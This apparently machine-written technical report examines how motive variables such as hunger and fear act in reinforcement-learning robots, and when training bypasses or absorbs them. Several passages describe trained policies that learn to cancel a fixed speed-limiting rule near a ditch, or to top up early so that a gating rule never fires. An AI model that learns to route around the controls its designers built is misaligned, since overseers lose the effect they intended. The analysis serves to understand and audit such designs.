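# Motive signals in learning agents: which ones training can bypass and which it can only absorb

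## Motive variables and the four routes by which they act

A motive variable is a quantity that designed code computes inside an artificial agent to influence the agent's behavior. Hunger, fear and curiosity are common examples. The names come from psychology, but the quantities are often simple. A robot's hunger, for instance, may be just one minus its battery level. Researchers have built such variables into learning agents since the 1990s, mostly to make robots switch between tasks as their needs change, to speed up learning, or to help people understand what a machine is doing.

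The rest of the agent learns, and training changes it to collect more reward, whether or not hunger keeps the role the designer intended. Training can *bypass* the variable, so that the code still computes hunger, with every connection in place, but changes in hunger no longer change behaviour as designed. It can instead *absorb* the variable, so that the effect hunger had during training is stored in the agent's weights and remains after an engineer deletes the variable. The outcome depends largely on the variable's *route*, the place where it enters the agent. It can be an input to the network, a term in the reward, a rule outside the network that restricts or replaces actions, or a control on how the agent learns and explores.

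### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, or to a probability for each action. In many current agents the policy is a neural network (the policy network), and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

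Training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off still counts for about 35% of an immediate one; with γ = 0.3 it counts for practically nothing. A value function estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given situation, or from a given action in that situation (an action value). Many algorithms learn from the gap between successive estimates. If the agent receives reward r while moving from situation s to situation s′, the gap is

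δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the value function. The usual name for δ is the temporal-difference error, and a positive δ means that things went better than the value function predicted.

A gradient update shifts every weight a little in the direction that most improves the training objective. The learning rate α sets the size of the shift: new weights = old weights + α × gradient. The agent also has to explore by trying actions that do not look best yet. One common method gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and τ is a temperature. If two actions have values 1 and 0.5, the agent picks the better one more than 99% of the time at τ = 0.1, but only about 62% of the time at τ = 1.

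### Where hunger could enter a foraging robot

Suppose a wheeled robot collects apples in an orchard and earns one point of reward for each apple it delivers. At every step it can search, pick up an apple, drive to its charger or wait. The designer has written formulas for hunger and fear, and training does not change them. Hunger is h = 1 − e, where e is the robot's energy reading, from 0 for an empty battery to 1 for a full one. Fear is f = max(0, 1 − d/2), where d is the distance in metres to a steep ditch on one side of the orchard, so fear is 0 at two metres or more and 1 at the edge.

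The designer can feed hunger to the policy network as one more *network input*, next to the camera image and the other observations o:

proposed action = π(o, h)

Here π is the policy. The designer hopes the network will learn to head for the charger when h is high. The formula contains no such rule, so training has to produce it. The designer decides separately whether to also give the network the raw energy reading e.

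Hunger can instead enter the *reward*:

r = apples delivered − λh

The factor λ sets the weight of hunger relative to apples in the reward. With λ = 0.1, a step at half charge reduces the reward by a twentieth of the value of an apple. Many builders instead reward the fall in hunger from one step to the next rather than penalizing its level. In either version, the network need not receive h as an input.

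An *action gate* is fixed code that sits between the network and the wheels and can block, replace or reweight what the network proposes:

executed action = "drive to charger" if h > 0.8, otherwise the proposed action

With a gate in place, the robot may carry out a different action from the one the network outputs. Fear can also be gated, for instance by a rule that blocks forward motion whenever f exceeds 0.9.

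Finally, hunger can adjust the *learning settings*, meaning the learning rate, the exploration level or the discount factor:

α = α₀(1 + h), or τ = τ₀(1 + h)

Under these formulas, a robot with an empty battery makes updates twice as large as one with a full battery, or chooses its actions more randomly. The opposite sign is just as easy to defend. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of machines that regulate their own internal states, describes a "conservative" design that lowers the temperature as the agent's condition worsens and an "active-search" design that raises it.

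These designs differ in when hunger can affect the robot's behavior. As an input or in a gate, hunger can act at every step for as long as the robot runs. In the reward or the learning rate, it acts only through weight updates, so the current value of h cannot affect the wheels once training ends. Hunger that acts through temperature changes both the robot's current action and the experience from which it learns.

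### The survey behind the routes

Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, reviewed 52 papers that they found by searching Google Scholar and by following citations to a few core works. In this literature, "emotion" covers bodily drives such as hunger, measures of novelty, and named emotions such as anger. The same name can also stand for different quantities, so readers have to check the formula to know what a "fear" variable measures. Gadanho and Hallam computed fear from collisions, Salichs and Malfaz computed it from the worst action value on record for a situation, and Moerland's earlier agent computed it from temporal-difference errors that it anticipated by simulating ahead.

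Their survey sorts what emotions do in an agent into five categories: state modification, reward modification, action selection, meta-learning and epiphenomenon.

State modification corresponds to the network input, although many older agents derived their policy from stored action values. The social robot Maggie (Castro-González et al., 2013) normally includes its dominant drive in the state it uses to choose actions. When fear passes a threshold, it replaces that drive, so Maggie learns separate action values for fearful situations. Maggie had fewer harmful interactions than a version without fear.

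The standard early example of reward modification is Gadanho and Hallam's simulated robot (1998, 2001). Its hunger rose while it went without food, and its pain rose with collisions. Code combined these and other internal variables into happiness, sadness, fear and anger, and positive emotion served as the reward. The emotional robot collided less and earned a higher average reward.

The action-selection category contains the clearest precursors of the action gate. Hasson and colleagues (2011) gave a navigating robot a frustration variable that rose when the robot made no progress. High frustration made the robot switch to a different target, which let it escape deadlocks. Other members of the category resemble the gate less closely. Matsuda and colleagues (2011) gave their agents a separate value function for fear, which helped determine their actions. The agents learned this function from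 penalties, so it is not fixed code like a gate.

In this survey, meta-learning means adjusting the learning settings. Blanchard and Cañamero (2005) computed a robot's comfort from its average reward and used it to adjust the learning rate. Several later systems drew on Kenji Doya's proposal that particular brain chemicals control particular learning settings.

The remaining case is the epiphenomenon, an emotion that the agent computes but that doesn't affect its learning or choices. Kim and Kwon (2010) used one to drive a robot's facial avatar, voice, ear movements and music during a question game. Participants found the emotional robot more pleasant and correctly identified some of the internal evaluations behind its expressions.

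These categories overlap, most clearly for exploration temperature. Broekens and colleagues let an emotional variable set the temperature, and the survey by Moerland and colleagues lists that work under action selection. Shi and colleagues did much the same with anger, but the survey lists their work under meta-learning. Moerland and colleagues acknowledge that temperature is technically a learning parameter too. This report treats it as a learning setting because it changes how widely the agent samples its options without changing their ranking.

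More recent classifications are similar. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of theories and debates, divides emotions into only two groups: those that condition behaviour, which roughly correspond to the input, and those that serve as goals for learning, which roughly correspond to the reward.

The reported benefits deserve some caution, because Moerland and colleagues found no test scenario that other researchers had reproduced and often could not work out how an implementation functioned. They group the results under learning efficiency, the realism of the emotions, and interaction with people, none of which covers whether a fully trained agent still responds to its motive variable. They note that emotions of this kind may persist after learning has converged, but the signal can persist without affecting what the agent does.

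### An agent that uses several routes

Many agents fit more than one category. Maggie, for instance, also received reward for improvements in its overall well-being. A fuller example is the agent von Haugwitz built for a 2012 master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Modulating Reinforcement-Learning Parameters Using Agent Emotions*. Moerland and colleagues classify the agent under meta-learning, but its motive variables act in three places.

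Three of them, Hunger, Fatigue and Interest, are network inputs, together with two flags for whether food and other agents are present. A set of fuzzy-logic rules computes Happiness, Surprise, Fear, Anger and other emotions from the agent's assessment of events. The change in Happiness is the reward, minus a penalty for pointless actions such as resting when not tired. Surprise, Fear and Anger then control the learning settings:

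| Setting | Calm agent | Emotion at its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the policy | 0.2 | 0.05 (Surprise) |
| Learning rate of the value function | 0.1 | 0.01 (Surprise) |
| Discount factor | 0.3 | 0.1 (Fear) |
| Temperature | 0.01 | 0.1 (Anger) |

Surprise slows learning in this system. It rises when an action fails, and because failures mostly have causes outside the agent's control, von Haugwitz wanted the agent to learn less from them.

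The test put four identical agents in a virtual world with one item of food at a time. For the first three quarters of each run, fires broke out at random and forced nearby agents to drop what they were doing and flee. The fire, not the Fear variable, triggered this escape, so the action gate is the one route that the motive variables did not use. In 20 runs with adjustable settings, the agents learned a little more slowly at first than in 20 runs with fixed settings, but were slightly happier once the fires stopped. In a conference paper of the same title, von Haugwitz, Kitamura and Takashima (2012) call the gain marginal.

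The two versions differed only in their learning settings, so even that small gain is evidence only about those settings, not about whether the trained network still used Hunger as an input. The score was average Happiness, which was also the source of the agents' reward.

### Variables that are only displayed

Candia-Rivera distinguishes internal variables that influence control from "passive telemetry", which an agent reports without using. A display-only variable is passive telemetry and falls outside the definition of a motive variable. The two can look alike to an observer, because a light labelled "fear" glows the same way whether or not the fear variable affects anything else in the agent.

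A current example is the Insight signal of Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*. People who teach robots often misjudge whether the robot is learning. In an existing collection of 816 statements by observers, the authors found remarks such as "The robot is not learning here at all" about agents that were in fact exploring. Their remedy is to display the average size of the temporal-difference error over the last N steps:

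Insight = (|δ₁| + … + |δ_N|) / N

The sign of each error is dropped, because a bad surprise involves as much learning as a good one. The signal was tested on a simulated cleaning robot in an 8 × 8 grid with dirt to clean, vases to avoid and an exit to reach, using N = 5 and 300 episodes per run. Early in training, the signal peaked where the robot met rewards. As the robot began to master the task, the peak moved back towards the start of the episode. This is good evidence that Insight tracks learning. Because the evaluation was a simulation, it does not show that teachers would understand the display or teach better with it.

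Even a display can affect an agent indirectly. A teacher who notices the signal may give different feedback, and the agent learns from it. The variable would then reach the policy through the teacher, by a path that does not appear in the agent's code.

### Who builds such agents now

In computational neuroscience, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) proposes a theory of animals and robots that learn to keep internal quantities such as temperature or hydration near a set point. The agents observe these quantities, and their reward depends on them. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies the same approach to pairs of agents. In one condition, each agent's network also receives its partner's internal state.

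Others focus on the learner's own errors or on danger. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) computes stress from disappointing outcomes and curiosity from failed predictions, and *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) uses fear as a reward signal.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines fear as a mix of predicted safety violations and the uncertainty of the car's world model, the learned component that predicts what will happen next. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert or a fallback controller takes over. The threshold falls as the situation becomes less familiar. The same fear variable also lowers the value estimates that train the driving policy. A car trained this way might therefore avoid a dangerous junction because fear triggered a takeover or because its own policy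 had learned to stay away, and an observer could not tell which from the route alone.

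## What counts as bypassing a motive, and what counts as absorbing it

Suppose an engineer wants to know why the self-driving car avoids the dangerous junction. She can set fear to zero in the trained network, without changing anything else, and see whether the car now drives through. She can also change how fear works and train a new car from scratch to see whether it still avoids the junction. If the original car drives through once fear is zeroed, fear was still influencing its choice. If it stays away regardless, but a car trained without fear drives through, then fear shaped the weights during training, and they now produce the avoidance without it.

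The two experiments differ in whether training comes before or after the change. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call a change "post-policy" if it comes after the agents have settled on their policies, and "pre-policy" if the agents can still adapt to it. In their running example, a worker chooses whether to go to university and a firm's hiring system chooses whether to offer a job. If someone forces the worker to attend and the hiring system cannot adjust, the worker's expected wellbeing is −1.5 or 3.5, depending on which stable pair of policies the two had settled on. If a lottery decides who attends and the hiring system adapts to that, a degree no longer signals anything, the system offers everyone a job, and the figure is 4.25. (Forced attendance and a lottery are different changes, so timing does not explain the whole gap.)

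### Mechanised causal graphs

A causal graph draws each quantity in a system as a node, with an arrow from X to Y if changing only X would change Y. Ordinary causal graphs don't represent the possibility that an agent could have learned a different policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) represents this possibility with mechanised causal graphs, a variant of a tool from Hammond and colleagues.

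Their smallest example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ordinary graph has three nodes in a row:

choice → position → cheese eaten or not

In the mechanised graph, each of these nodes also has a mechanism node, which fixes how the original node depends on the nodes before it. The position's mechanism is the slip probability, the last node's mechanism is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the choice's mechanism is the mouse's decision rule. Arrows can also connect mechanisms. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is on the right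 only 10% of the time, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned this goes left. So there is an arrow from the cheese probability to the decision rule.

In what Kenton and colleagues call an object-level intervention, the experimenter lets the mouse learn, then moves the cheese to the left in a single episode. The mouse still goes right because it has had no chance to adapt. In a mechanism intervention, the experimenter moves the cheese in every episode, lets the mouse learn from that, and examines the resulting decision rule.

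For the orchard robot, the ordinary nodes are the energy reading e, hunger h, the proposed action, the executed action and the reward. The mechanism of hunger is its formula, h = 1 − e, and the mechanism of the proposed action is the network's weights. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) adapts the formalism to policies that, like this one, are defined by a list of parameters. An arrow from hunger to the proposed action means the trained robot responds to its current hunger. An arrow from the hunger formula to the weights means a different formula would have produced a different robot. Either arrow can exist without the other. Mechanism arrows can also form loops, as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) points out. A designer creates one by retuning the formula after watching the trained robot.

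Changing the formula makes the experiment a mechanism intervention only if someone then retrains the robot. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about trained networks, distinguishes hard interventions, such as setting a neuron to zero, from soft ones, which replace one computation with another. Replacing h = 1 − e with h = (1 − e)² in a finished robot is a soft intervention, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so here it belongs with setting h by hand.

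### The definitions

Write w for the trained weights, s for the situation, and B(w, h, s) for what the robot does, meaning its executed action or the probabilities of its possible actions. The swap test keeps w and s fixed and compares

B(w, h, s) with B(w, h′, s)

Training has *bypassed* a motive variable if the variable is still connected, but swapping its value while the weights stay fixed does not change behaviour in the way the designers intended. The swap may last one step, or an engineer may hold the variable at some value for a whole run.

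For absorption, write W(M) for the weights that training produces when the variable works in manner M. The comparison is between

B(W(M), off, s) and B(W(M′), off, s)

where "off" means that the engineer has removed the motive variable from both robots before testing them. Training has *absorbed* an effect of the variable if these two robots behave differently. Changing the variable in either finished robot cannot produce or undo that difference, so only retraining reveals it.

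A robot that sees its energy reading e and loses reward for being hungry learns to recharge early. It keeps doing so after an engineer deletes the hunger formula, so training has absorbed the effect of hunger. Another robot never sees e and drives to the charger whenever its hunger input exceeds 0.8. Because it stops recharging when that input disappears, training has not absorbed the effect.

Whether a motive has been bypassed depends on how it was designed to act. If hunger enters only through the reward, the designer never intended the current value of h to affect a trained robot's behavior, so if swapping that value changes nothing, the result should not be reported as a bypass. An input or a gate is meant to act while the robot runs, so the same result there counts against the design.

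The retraining comparison is harder to apply to neural networks. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one, so its policy never changes without a reason. But two neural networks trained with identical settings can end up with different habits. Comparing one robot trained with hunger to one trained without it therefore gives only weak evidence. An engineer needs several of each, and the difference between the groups must be larger than the differences within them.

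Both definitions concern behaviour, not what the network represents internally. A network can represent a goal that has only a weak effect on its behaviour. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) studied robots that follow written instructions and found that a linear readout could recover the requested target from inside the networks, yet by an attention-based measure the instruction contributed relatively little to the robots' actions. Changing the instruction still affected performance, so the instruction had a weak influence and was not completely bypassed.

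### Four ways to bypass

The orchard's charger stands next to the delivery bin. Plugging in after every delivery takes almost no extra time, so the robot learns to do that and *ignores* its hunger input, h. Setting h to 0 or 1 doesn't change the robot's behavior.

In the *replaced* case, the network receives both h and the raw energy reading e, and training settles on "charge if e < 0.2". In normal operation, this robot behaves just like one that follows "charge if h > 0.8", because h is always 1 − e. If an engineer sets h to 0.9 while the battery is nearly full, the robot keeps picking apples.

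Both rules earn the same reward, so the task does not determine which of them training finds. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) study this problem for prediction models in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They measure a model's reliance on a variable by dividing its expected error when that variable is scrambled by its ordinary expected error. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. They then compute the range of this ratio over all models that predict nearly as well as a reference model. A wide range means that equally good models can differ in how much they rely on the variable, as the robot's two rules do. Bypass is therefore a property of one trained network, and finding it in one robot does not establish it for another robot trained with the same script.

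Kenton and colleagues note that whether a node counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other nodes the modeller includes. Similarly, an auditor who treats h and e as a single "battery" node has to change both together, and will see the robot respond perfectly.

*Offset.* Fixed code slows the robot near the ditch:

executed speed = proposed speed − 0.5f

with speeds in metres per second. The network also receives f, and faster deliveries earn more. Training teaches the network to propose v + 0.5f, where v is the speed that earns most, and the robot passes the ditch at v whatever the value of f.

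The case is harder if the network does not receive f as an input but estimates the distance to the ditch from the camera image. Raising f by hand now does slow the robot, because the network's input does not reflect the change. But if the engineer retrains the network with the factor 0.5 changed to 0, and again with it changed to 1, the robot passes the ditch at v every time. The robot has bypassed fear if the designer promised that it would go slowly near ditches, but not if the designer promised only that each rise in f would lower its speed. Designers should therefore write down the intended effect before anyone runs a test.

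*Avoided.* The same slowing code makes the apples beside the ditch take longer to pick, so the robot learns to leave them on the trees, although the designer wanted it to pick them carefully. Fear now stays at 0 all day, and deleting it for a whole run changes nothing. If someone carries the robot to the ditch, it slows down as designed, so a swap test there would find no fault. The robot now bypasses the motive, but it has also absorbed the motive's earlier effect in its weights, since the habit of staying away came from the fear code and will outlast it.

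Offsetting and avoiding are both ways that training adapts to code that alters actions. Kenton and colleagues' graph for an agent whose decisions a human may override includes an arrow from the override mechanism to the agent's decision rule. The best available policy generally takes the override into account.

### Failures that look like a bypass

A motive that is outweighed by other rewards has not been bypassed. For example, a robot keeps picking apples with a low battery because the reward for apples is so large. Its hunger still affects training, so if the reward for apples were reduced enough, or the penalty for hunger increased enough, retraining would produce a robot that recharges.

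In other cases the motive variable itself is wrong. Suppose the energy sensor sticks at 90%, so h stays at 0.1 while the battery runs flat and the robot stops between two trees. If an engineer sets h to 0.9 by hand, the robot drives straight to the charger. The fault is therefore between the battery and h, and the network's response to hunger is intact.

A network that is too small or was trained too briefly also fails the swap test, so its failure is harder to distinguish from a bypass. The definition should therefore require that the network could have learned the designed response. One check is to write a simple policy that uses hunger as intended and compare its reward with the network's. If the simple policy earns clearly more, using hunger would have raised the network's reward, and the network failed to learn to do so. If the two earn the same, using hunger as intended offered no advantage.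 A second check is to train an identical network to copy the simple policy, which shows whether a network of that size can represent the response. These checks will not settle every case, because a large enough network can still get stuck on a poor policy.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a robot recharges every four hours by the clock, and its battery happens to be low each time. Its logs look like those of a robot that recharges because it is hungry. But if an engineer sets the hunger signal h to 0.9 after one hour, the robot keeps working, and if she sets h to 0.1 after four hours, it recharges anyway. These tests show that the clock has replaced hunger in controlling when the robot recharges.

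A serious objection to this verdict is that high hunger after one hour never occurred in training, so the test measures how the network extrapolates and may not reflect what it used in normal operation. Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* how badly such tests can mislead. They simulated data in which ten inputs had known effects on an outcome and two of the inputs were strongly correlated. They trained models on the data, scrambled one input at a time and ranked the inputs by how much the predictions suffered. Neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees) ranked the correlated pair above three inputs with the same true effect, and frequently above one with a 20% larger effect. Scrambling one of a correlated pair creates combinations that the models never saw. In their example, testing how much pregnancy matters this way gives the model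 as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

They recommend alternatives such as removing or scrambling the input and then retraining. For the clock robot, that would show that the job can be done just as well without hunger, but not what this particular robot does when a cold night drains the battery in an hour. If the designer added hunger for nights like that, the design has to handle this odd combination of inputs, and the robot's failure there is a bypass, whatever caused it. If the battery can never drain early, the failure has no practical consequence. The objection is stronger against a robot that passes the test, because its response to an unfamiliar combination could be an accident of extrapolation.

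The next robot trained in three storage rooms. It goes to the charger when hungry in each of them, but in a fourth room it wanders until the battery dies. It has bypassed hunger only in the fourth room, so we need to say which situations a verdict covers. The fourth room counts as a case of an ignored motive even though training never included it, because the other three rooms show that the network can learn to respond to hunger, and nothing in training required that response to carry over. Training in more varied rooms would probably fix this, and a larger network may not help.

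The last robot drives away from the charger when it is hungry. Hunger strongly affects it, so it would pass any test that looks only for a change in behaviour. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) studies a robotic endoscope that takes written instructions. Replacing the instruction with an empty one, with the scene and the random noise fixed, shifted the predicted movements by 19.2 to 50.9 command units on average, depending on the task. This shows that the policy is sensitive to the text. The study uses separate physical trials to test whether the endoscope reaches the target named in the text.

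The backwards robot meets the definition of bypassed, because the designed effect is missing, but it fits none of the four kinds, so it is clearer to call this a reversed response. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar case in prediction, where a model treats a variable as raising the outcome when it really lowers it. Scrambling the variable makes such a model *more* accurate, so its reliance score falls below 1, and in many cases a model that doesn't use the variable does at least as well. Ordinary training should therefore tend to remove a reversed response wherever it reduces reward. If a finished robot has one, a likely explanation is that someone changed the sign of the variable after training, which makes it a badly computed motive.

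### Does "bypass" imply intent?

Bypassing is defined by behavior, so a network can bypass hunger without noticing the hunger variable and finding a way around it, as the word suggests. Applying the definition means comparing what the robot does at one value of h with what it does at another, then comparing that difference with what the designer wanted. The check for a network that is too weak also depends only on what networks do. A network therefore counts as bypassing hunger whether its hunger weights shrank to zero because they never affected the reward or it reasoned its way past the variable.

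A good reason to leave out motives of that sort is that behaviour alone does not generally determine what an agent is trying to achieve. Jørgensen and colleagues, who take a behavioural approach to agency themselves, point out that any behaviour is optimal for an agent that values every outcome equally. If the definition required intent, auditors would end up arguing about what the network was trying to achieve, when the practical question is whether the hunger input works.

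The objection is right that training can adapt to a motive variable systematically. Suppose a gate sends the robot for a full recharge whenever h exceeds 0.8, and the robot learns to top up briefly at 0.79 so that the gate never acts. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.6 and retrains, and the new robot tops up at 0.59, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adaptation as their test for goal-directed influence. But on their account, the agent that passes the test is the training process. The finished policy is generally not an agent in their sense, because its weights no longer change. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.6 without retraining, the original robot still waits until 0.79 to top up, so the gate sends it for a full recharge once h exceeds 0.6.

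## A motive given as an input: when the best policy can ignore it

Of the four routes, the network input leaves the most to training. A short argument suggests that the network often won't learn to act on hunger:

1. Training strengthens a network's reliance on an input only where that reliance improves the training objective.
2. If the other observations already contain everything hunger could add about which action earns more reward, relying on hunger improves nothing.
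3. So training gives the network no reason to rely on hunger.

The first premise nearly describes gradient updates, which raise the weight on hunger when that would have improved the objective on recent experience, regardless of the designer's plans for hunger. The word "only" in the premise is a little too strong, because experience is noisy and a weight can drift by chance.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. This premise is a claim about the task, so a designer can check it before training anything. It is easy to misread because hunger can predict reward without helping the robot choose an action. For example, if a low battery halved the harvest whatever the robot did, hunger would help predict how many apples the robot collected but wouldn't help it decide what to do next.

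### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, formalise the second premise with causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs with three types of node: structure nodes for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for what the agent maximises. An arrow from a node into a decision means that the agent observes that node's value before choosing. The graphs describe only what the best possible policy would do and leave out the training process.

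An observation is *material* if the best attainable expected utility falls when the agent loses access to it. Suppose the orchard robot starts each shift with a full or a low battery, with equal probability, and must either pick or charge first. Picking on a full battery brings in 10 apples. Picking on a low battery brings in none, because the robot gets stranded. Charging first always leaves time to pick 6. A robot that sees its hunger picks when full and charges when low, for an average of 8 apples. Without any information about its battery, the robot does best by always charging first, which brings in 6. Hunger is therefore material, because losing it lowers the best average by 2 apples a shift. If the camera also shows a charge light that is never wrong, the robot can average 8 apples by using the light alone, so hunger becomes immaterial.

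Often the arrows alone are enough to establish this. Everitt and colleagues call an observation X *nonrequisite* if

X ⊥ U | (the other observations, the decision)

where U stands for the utility nodes that the decision can affect. Once we know the other observations and the decision, X carries no further information about those utilities. The test on the graph is called d-separation, and it requires something to block every path between X and U. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, knowing B blocks the path. A collider A → B ← C works the other way round and blocks the path unless we know B or something downstream of it.

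One example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. The school affects the quality of an applicant's education, which affects the grade. In this hypothetical group, gender affects neither, so it is nonrequisite.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if an observation is nonrequisite in a graph, no choice of probabilities and payoffs for that graph can make it material. If it is requisite, at least one choice makes it material, but the orchard's actual probabilities and payoffs may not. For example, when the charger is next to the delivery bin, hunger is requisite but not material. So a designer can prove from the graph alone that a motive is dispensable, but needs the probabilities and payoffs to show that it isn't.

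A related concept applies to variables that the agent doesn't observe directly. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that in some situation, forcing the variable to a different value would change the decision. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The number of graduate students in her class can have a response incentive, since she knows it and it affects attendance. The reviews of her latest paper can't, because they don't affect the test results, and neither can student illness, because she can't know about it in advance. A response incentive is possible if and only if a directed path from the variable to the decision remains after deleting the arrows from nonrequisite observations into the decision.

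### Hunger as an input, then as an input and a reward

Suppose the orchard robot's reward counts only apples. The graph has arrows from energy e to hunger h, from h to the action, and from the action to the apples. It also has an arrow from e to the apples, because the robot can't pick with a flat battery.

If the network receives e as well as the hunger signal h, every path from h to the apples runs through e or the action. Conditioning on e and the action blocks these paths, so h is nonrequisite. The graph allows a response incentive on e but not on h, so an optimal robot can charge whenever its battery is low and still not react when an engineer changes h.

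If the network no longer receives e as an input, and nothing else reveals the battery level, the path from h back to e and on to the apples is open. Hunger is then the robot's only source of information about its battery, so the best policy may well need it, even though hunger does not appear in the reward formula.

If hunger is added to the reward, r = apples − λh, the penalty for present hunger doesn't affect which action is best, because no action can change how hungry the robot already is. The penalty for hunger at the next step does, because charging now raises the energy level later. This gives the robot a reason to keep its battery charged even if, for example, a backup supply lets it pick apples when the battery is flat. But a network that sees the energy level e can act on this reason without using h.

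| What the network sees besides hunger | Can the best policy ignore the hunger input? (reward: apples) | The same, with reward: apples − λh |
|---|---|---|
| The energy reading e | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing about the battery; a flat battery stops the robot | Not in general | Not in general |
| Nothing about the battery; a backup supply takes over | Yes | Not in general |

A designer who wants the hunger input to affect behavior should therefore first check what other inputs the network receives. Removing the energy reading makes the policy rely more on the hunger input than keeping the reading and adding hunger to the reward would.

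These results cover a single decision, whereas a real robot makes thousands. Everitt and colleagues either treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, or fix the policy for later steps and analyse the present one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the test for useful information to graphs with several decisions if they are "soluble", which roughly means that the best policies can be worked out one decision at a time. The graph does not show how strong an incentive is in either version, and both versions require the designer to know the graph's arrows. That requirement is easier to meet for a motive variable, because the designer wrote its formula.

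The theorem establishes only that some optimal policy ignores a nonrequisite observation. With e visible, "charge if e < 0.2" is such a policy, while "charge if h > 0.8" is equally good but uses h. Everitt and colleagues' proof constructs the first kind of policy by taking an optimal one and feeding it a constant in place of the nonrequisite observation. Fixing h at 0.3 in a robot that follows the second policy would produce a robot that never charges, because the construction needs an optimal policy that also acts well on combinations of readings that never occur together. So training can bypass a nonrequisite motive without losing reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

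### How much information can pass from hunger to action

Redundancy is rarely perfect. If a charge light in the camera image is right most of the time, information theory puts an upper bound on how much hunger can still matter.

Write m for the motive variable, a for the action and o for everything else the network observes. The entropy H(m) is the uncertainty about m in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(m | o) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows o. The conditional mutual information I(m; a | o) is the amount by which seeing the action as well reduces that uncertainty:

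I(m; a | o) = H(m | o) − H(m | a, o)

For a variable with separate values, such as hungry or not hungry, entropy is never negative. Dropping the last term can therefore only raise the right-hand side:

I(m; a | o) ≤ H(m | o)

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why robot policies can ignore written instructions that are predictable from the scene.

Suppose the robot is hungry half the time and the charge light is correct 95% of the time, whichever state it shows. Then

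H(m | o) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

At most 0.29 bits per decision can pass from hunger to action beyond what the light already conveys. If the light is broken and the scene reveals nothing about hunger, the limit is 1 bit. The limit also depends on how the light fails. If the light is always right but out of view in 5% of the images, the limit is only 0.05 bits on average.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the bound to the training loss of robots that learn by copying demonstrations. The lowest achievable loss is H(a | o, m) with the extra input and H(a | o) without it. The difference is again the mutual information, so ignoring the input raises the lowest achievable loss by at most H(m | o). When H(m | o) is small enough, the training loss can be nearly the same whether or not the network uses the input.

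For an agent trained on reward, bits can be a poor measure of how much reward a motive signal adds. The robot with the 95% light and no hunger input does best by trusting the light, and averages 7.75 apples a shift. Hunger would raise that to 8, so it is worth a quarter of an apple, down from 2 when the robot had no light. Now suppose a stranded robot loses 100 apples because someone has to fetch it. Trusting a "full" light then yields 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 apples on average, so the robot without hunger does better to charge every time and get 6. The robot with hunger still gets 8. Hunger is worth 2 apples again, although the ceiling is still 0.29 bits. Designers often add motives for rare emergencies, where a few hundredths of a bit can be valuable.

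A second limit is that I(h; a | e) measures correlation rather than cause. When e is visible, a robot that follows "charge if h > 0.8" has I(h; a | e) = 0, since anyone who knows e already knows what the robot will do. Yet the robot would act differently if an engineer moved h across that threshold. Lian and colleagues write that the bound prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image captures. This is correct about statistical dependence in the training data, but it doesn't show which input the network uses.

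Xu and colleagues fill this gap by also assuming that the policy without the extra input is simpler and that training will therefore find it. This may be reasonable for robots that have to interpret sentences. It looks doubtful for hunger, because hunger is a single clean number, while the competing evidence is a small light somewhere in a camera image. I expect the network to learn to use hunger first, and the bound gives no reason to think otherwise.

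### A partner's distress, observed or coupled

The closest experimental test uses agents that can feed a partner. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) compares agents that observe a partner's need with agents whose own drive includes that need. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* repeats the comparison and adds agents that must infer the need from outward signs.

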